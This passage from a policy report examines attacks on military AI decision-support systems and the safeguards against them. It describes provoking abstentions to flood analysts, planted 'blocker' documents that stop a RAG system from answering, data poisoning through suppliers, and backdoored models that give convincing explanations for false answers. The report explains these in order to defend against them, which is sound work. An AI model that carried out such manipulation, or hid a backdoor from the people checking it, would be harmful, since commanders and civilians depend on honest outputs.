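With these penalties, the system should abstain when the chance of attack is between 2 and 60 per cent. If the analysts are busy and the penalty for a review rises to 4, the range narrows to between 4 and 20 per cent. Real analysts make mistakes, which narrows it further. The rule also needs a trustworthy probability, which the system lacks in a sparse region. There, a detector or a gap map may have to trigger abstention, regardless of the model's probability.

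What happens when a system declines to answer matters as much as the threshold for declining. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes systems that pass the case to a human expert from those that fall back on a default ranking. A navy could also use a standing rule, such as sending an aircraft to look at any group of ships that the system cannot classify. If the default is to raise no alert, declining to classify a group has the same effect as classifying it as harmless.

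People may take a system's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, even when the system asks for their judgment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions and told them when it did. Withholding partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing something that was there. A duty officer who reacted the same way would miss more attacks.

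Stating the reason for declining might help, because an officer who reads "No winter records from this strait" knows what evidence to look for, unlike one who sees a blank field. Pfaff recommends that interfaces make uncertainty visible without overwhelming the user, and suggests measuring how often a system's inputs go beyond its training data. Neither idea has evidence comparable to the clinicians' study.

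### How an opponent could provoke abstention

A system that abstains on unfamiliar inputs responds to unusual behaviour more predictably than an ordinary model does, and an adversary can use that to slow decisions without making the system give a wrong answer. Suppose the navy's analysts can review 12 cases an hour and normally receive 8. An adversary sends out fishing boats that move in odd patterns, which adds another 8 an hour. The backlog grows by 4 cases an hour, so after six hours 24 cases are waiting and a new one takes two hours to reach an analyst.

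Researchers have produced the same effect in other kinds of system. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes small changes to an input that enlarge the set of answers a conformal predictor returns until it is of little use, even when the attacker does not know the defender's target. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can make these sets too large to use or make them overstate the model's certainty. For language models, *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studies planted "blocker" documents that stop a system from answering a chosen question. Searches for that question retrieved the documents more than 97 per cent of the time. Searches for unrelated questions never did, so an officer who asked one of those would have noticed no fault.

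The navy can limit the damage by reviewing the potentially most dangerous cases first and by tracking where the system abstains. A sudden rise in abstentions in one strait is evidence that something there has changed, though the cause may be an adversary, the weather or a faulty sensor. The navy also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. An adversary can hide a warship among these cases if they expire without an alert, but if the navy sends an aircraft to check each one, the adversary can exhaust patrol crews by using fishing boats to trigger abstentions.

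## Testing, buying and operating systems that may be compromised

An attack's success can depend on how officers react to false alarms, abstentions and planted reports, which testing the software alone cannot measure. Armed forces therefore also need to test whole systems, including the staff who use them. They have to consider the same threats when choosing suppliers, and plan what to do if they discover that a system they rely on is compromised.

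### Testing the software and its users together

A red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary and attack its own organisation's systems. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build one for military AI. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that the findings may not carry over to real operations. SABER will red-team existing systems in a series of realistic exercises. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine several kinds of attack.

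SABER is probably still running, since proposals were due in May 2025 and it has a 24-month schedule. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" and limits the work to autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Some of the methods may suit a DSS, but attacks on a driverless vehicle will reveal little about how a staff officer reacts to a false report.

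An exercise could give analysts plausible but false DSS outputs and count how many they catch. Suppose the organisers plant 20 wrong targets in a long list and the analysts reject 12 of them. The catch rate is 60 per cent, although with only 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The organisers can also use this rate to estimate roughly how many unplanted mistakes remain. If the analysts found 9 unplanted mistakes, and these are as easy to spot as the planted ones, then those 9 are about 60 per cent of the total. The list therefore began with about 15 unplanted mistakes, and about 6 remain.

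The result depends on where the organisers plant the errors. If they change only the final list, a reviewer who opens the database will find the correct entry. If they change the database entry as well, everything the reviewer normally consults will agree, as it did for the school in Minab, and only outside evidence will expose the error. People who know they are in an exercise also tend to look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate probably overstates the real one. Afterwards the organisers have to remove every false record and any summaries based on it, because any left behind would poison the system.

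### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires tests to show that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The relevant staff must also be able to audit the weapons' data sources. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

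None of this applies to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The directive therefore covers a missile that flies to a target chosen by an operator, which is a semi-autonomous weapon, but not the software that recommended the target, which is not a weapon. IAPS attributes this lack of scrutiny to a flawed presumption that decision-support systems preserve human judgment because they influence the use of force but do not carry it out. The boundary is less clear for a system like the XVIII Airborne Corps's, which automatically sends fire orders to artillery once a human approves.

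In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the update should settle how the policy treats AI that proposes courses of action. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further, proposing to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring parts of Maven under the directive's testing rules, but each significant software update might then need further testing. Some members of Congress fear that the update will weaken safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he did not want the Pentagon to change policy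 without thinking through the consequences.

Other Pentagon policies do cover decision-support systems, but they are weaker. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had also filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

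Britain and NATO also rely on broad standards. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British rulebook JSP 936 (2024) as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles, revised in 2024, as requiring "clear human responsibility". These phrases help establish who is responsible for a decision but don't specify what that person has to check.

### What Congress has ordered

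Congress was more specific about AI security in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections are directly relevant to compromised systems.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), by the U.S. Congress, requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, among other threats, and set standards for testing and monitoring. It must also provide for training staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI.

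*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for contractors and then write it into procurement rules. The section names data poisoning as a supply-chain risk and covers training data and model weights as well as finished software. However, the Pentagon must weigh better security against slower AI development, and the section sets no deadline for completing the framework.

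*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), by the U.S. Congress, creates a team under the chief digital and AI officer to write a common method for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must then use that method to assess every "major" system, meaning one that has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

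| Deadline | Requirement | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Form the assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on current AI security | 1512 |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the assessment method | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | 1533 |

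None of the three sections requires the Pentagon to publish its findings, so outsiders may not learn whether a particular system passed.

Maven, with more than 100,000 users, passes the 500-user threshold, but the threshold excludes a warning system that 60 officers use to watch one remote strait, even though that system may be more exposed to poisoning and its mistakes could start a war. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, criticise this exclusion because some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also note that Congress set no minimum standard of performance and that developers release new models many times a year, while the first assessments may not finish until 2028. The section also does not require separate scores for rare cases, so a model could pass and still fail in the strait.

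### What buyers can ask of suppliers

The most detailed official advice on poisoned data is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is not binding, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

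The agencies recommend a signed database in which users can add entries but nobody can change earlier ones unnoticed. Whoever revises a dataset signs the new version, so a false record can be traced to the account that introduced it. The agencies also recommend retesting a model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. The imaginary navy would therefore retest its model after adding each batch of labelled episodes from the two straits.

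The agencies advise buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This certification has limited value because a supplier who has never noticed a backdoor can sign it honestly. The agencies acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it for now.

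Some of the other advice works less well against the attacks that matter most for sparse data. The agencies suggest outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, but in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data did little to reduce the poison's effect. They also suggest trusting web material only if it appears on many sites. That makes an attack harder, but the Pravda network alone has about 150 sites.

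The agencies' rule for telling an attack from data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time, has a similar weakness. They advise that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones attacks. But an adversary who sends a few disguised ships through a strait each year changes the data gradually, and the collapse of traffic through Hormuz in 2026 was both abrupt and real. The rule is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it cannot identify the cause.

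### Safeguards during operations

Even a well-tested system can be compromised after it enters service. Several operating safeguards limit the damage, each against a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing every claim to its source | A guess that looks like established intelligence | Analysts' time | The source may itself be false |
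| Confirmation from an independent source | A false record or signal | Delay | The two sources may share an origin |
| Logs | An error that nobody can reconstruct | Storage and secrecy | They help mostly after the event |
| Rollback to an earlier model | A poisoned update | Loss of recent data | The poison may be older than the saved model |
| Practised fallback without AI | A system that has failed or lost its users' trust | Training time and extra staff | Much less work gets done |

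The tests on AI research agents provide some support for tracing, because the agents fully accepted false data until they were told to audit its provenance. Tracing would also have helped in the Chinese cargo ship case, because a label showing that the central claim came from a chatbot would have given commanders a reason to look for the evidence behind it.

Checking targets against a second source removes far fewer errors if that source is not independent. Suppose a DSS proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. An independent source confirms 90 per cent of the correct targets and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the 860 confirmed targets, 5 are wrong, or 0.6 per cent. Now suppose half of the 50 errors come from a database that the second source also uses, and it confirms all 25 of those along with 10 per cent of the rest. About 28 wrong targets are then confirmed, or 3.1 per cent of all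 confirmed targets. In both cases 95 correct targets go unconfirmed, and someone has to check them another way or drop them.

Staff therefore have to trace both reports back to a sensor or a person before they count one as confirmation of the other. In Minab, commercial satellite images offered evidence that did not depend on the targeting database. In a remote strait there may be no second source, and a strict rule requiring independent confirmation would then forbid any use of force, even against a real attack. A force could exempt immediate self-defence, but an adversary might then try to fake an imminent attack.

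A useful log records the model's version, the data and documents it used, its output and what the officer did with it. A new Pentagon instruction requires developers who write software with AI to keep a similar record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It does not set rules for how commanders use a DSS. Logs also need to be easy to find, which the analyst's 2019 remark about the Minab site was not.

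Rollback works only if the force has kept a version from before the attack and knows when the attack began. Suppose the navy updates its model every month and discovers in September that a supplier has sent it false records since March. The February version is free of them, but it also lacks six months of genuine data, including any on a missile boat that first appeared in May. Rolling back would therefore reopen a data gap that an adversary could exploit. The adversary might achieve part of this effect merely by convincing the navy that its recent data were suspect.

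Working without the system is the last resort, and probably the option that reduces capacity the most. RAND recommends recovery plans and fallback options for military AI but gives no evidence on how well they work. Maven cut the number of people the XVIII Airborne Corps needed a hundredfold. A staff that saves as much labour and handles 340 targets a day with the software could handle three or four without it. IAPS also warns that repeated reliance on AI recommendations may erode people's ability to make complex assessments themselves. Switching the system off during exercises would preserve those skills and show how much staff can still do without it.

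### The IAPS proposals and the case for speed

IAPS wants the Pentagon to make safeguards of this kind compulsory. Its memo has four recommendations:

- **Accountability:** Directive 3000.09 should cover decision-support systems. One named person in the chain of command should answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and operators should carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. The Pentagon should keep logs and conduct legal reviews of these systems as a "means or method of warfare".
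- **Research:** The Pentagon should pay for more testing now, before the assessment method under section 1533 is ready. Tests should include simulated "military ranges" with time pressure and a risk of escalation.
- **Procurement:** Suppliers should have to show that a system resists manipulation, provide a readable account of its reasoning and declare where its workings cannot be explained.
- **Training:** Operators, commanders and technical staff should all learn how these systems fail.

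Naming one responsible person is easy and makes it harder for everybody to assume that someone else has checked, but it does not give that person better evidence. A readable account of a model's reasoning can expose a planted document if the model cites it, but a model with a backdoor might give a convincing explanation for a false answer. IAPS asks for accounts that match the model's actual reasoning, which is harder to verify than readability.

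The requirement to review every target at every stage takes the most labour. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes at each of three stages. Reviewing 340 targets a day would then take 510 hours, or about 64 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day of the Iran campaign, with more than 1,000 targets, would have required about 190 people. Those are large numbers of trained people, but far fewer than the 2,000 whom Maven helped to replace in one corps. Some of the labour that AI saves could be used to check its results.

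Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay is also dangerous. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes possible systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. It also states that AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

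The case for speed is strongest for targets that move. Suppose a DSS proposes 100 fixed buildings and 100 mobile missile launchers as targets, and 5 of each are mistakes. An extra check catches 4 of every 5 mistakes but takes long enough for 40 per cent of the launchers to drive away.

| | Fixed buildings | Mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strikes without the check | 5 | 5 |
| Mistaken strikes with the check | 1 | At most 1 |
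| Genuine targets that escape during the check | 0 | 38 |

For the buildings, the check prevents four mistaken strikes and no target escapes. For the launchers, it prevents at least four mistaken strikes but lets 38 real launchers escape, and each may fire at a city or a base. The school in Minab was a fixed building, so a longer review there would probably have sacrificed little military advantage.

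A force could therefore require independent confirmation for fixed targets and allow faster decisions for mobile ones. The faster decisions would need their own safeguards, because an adversary who learned of the rule could try to pass off a civilian vehicle as a launcher about to leave.
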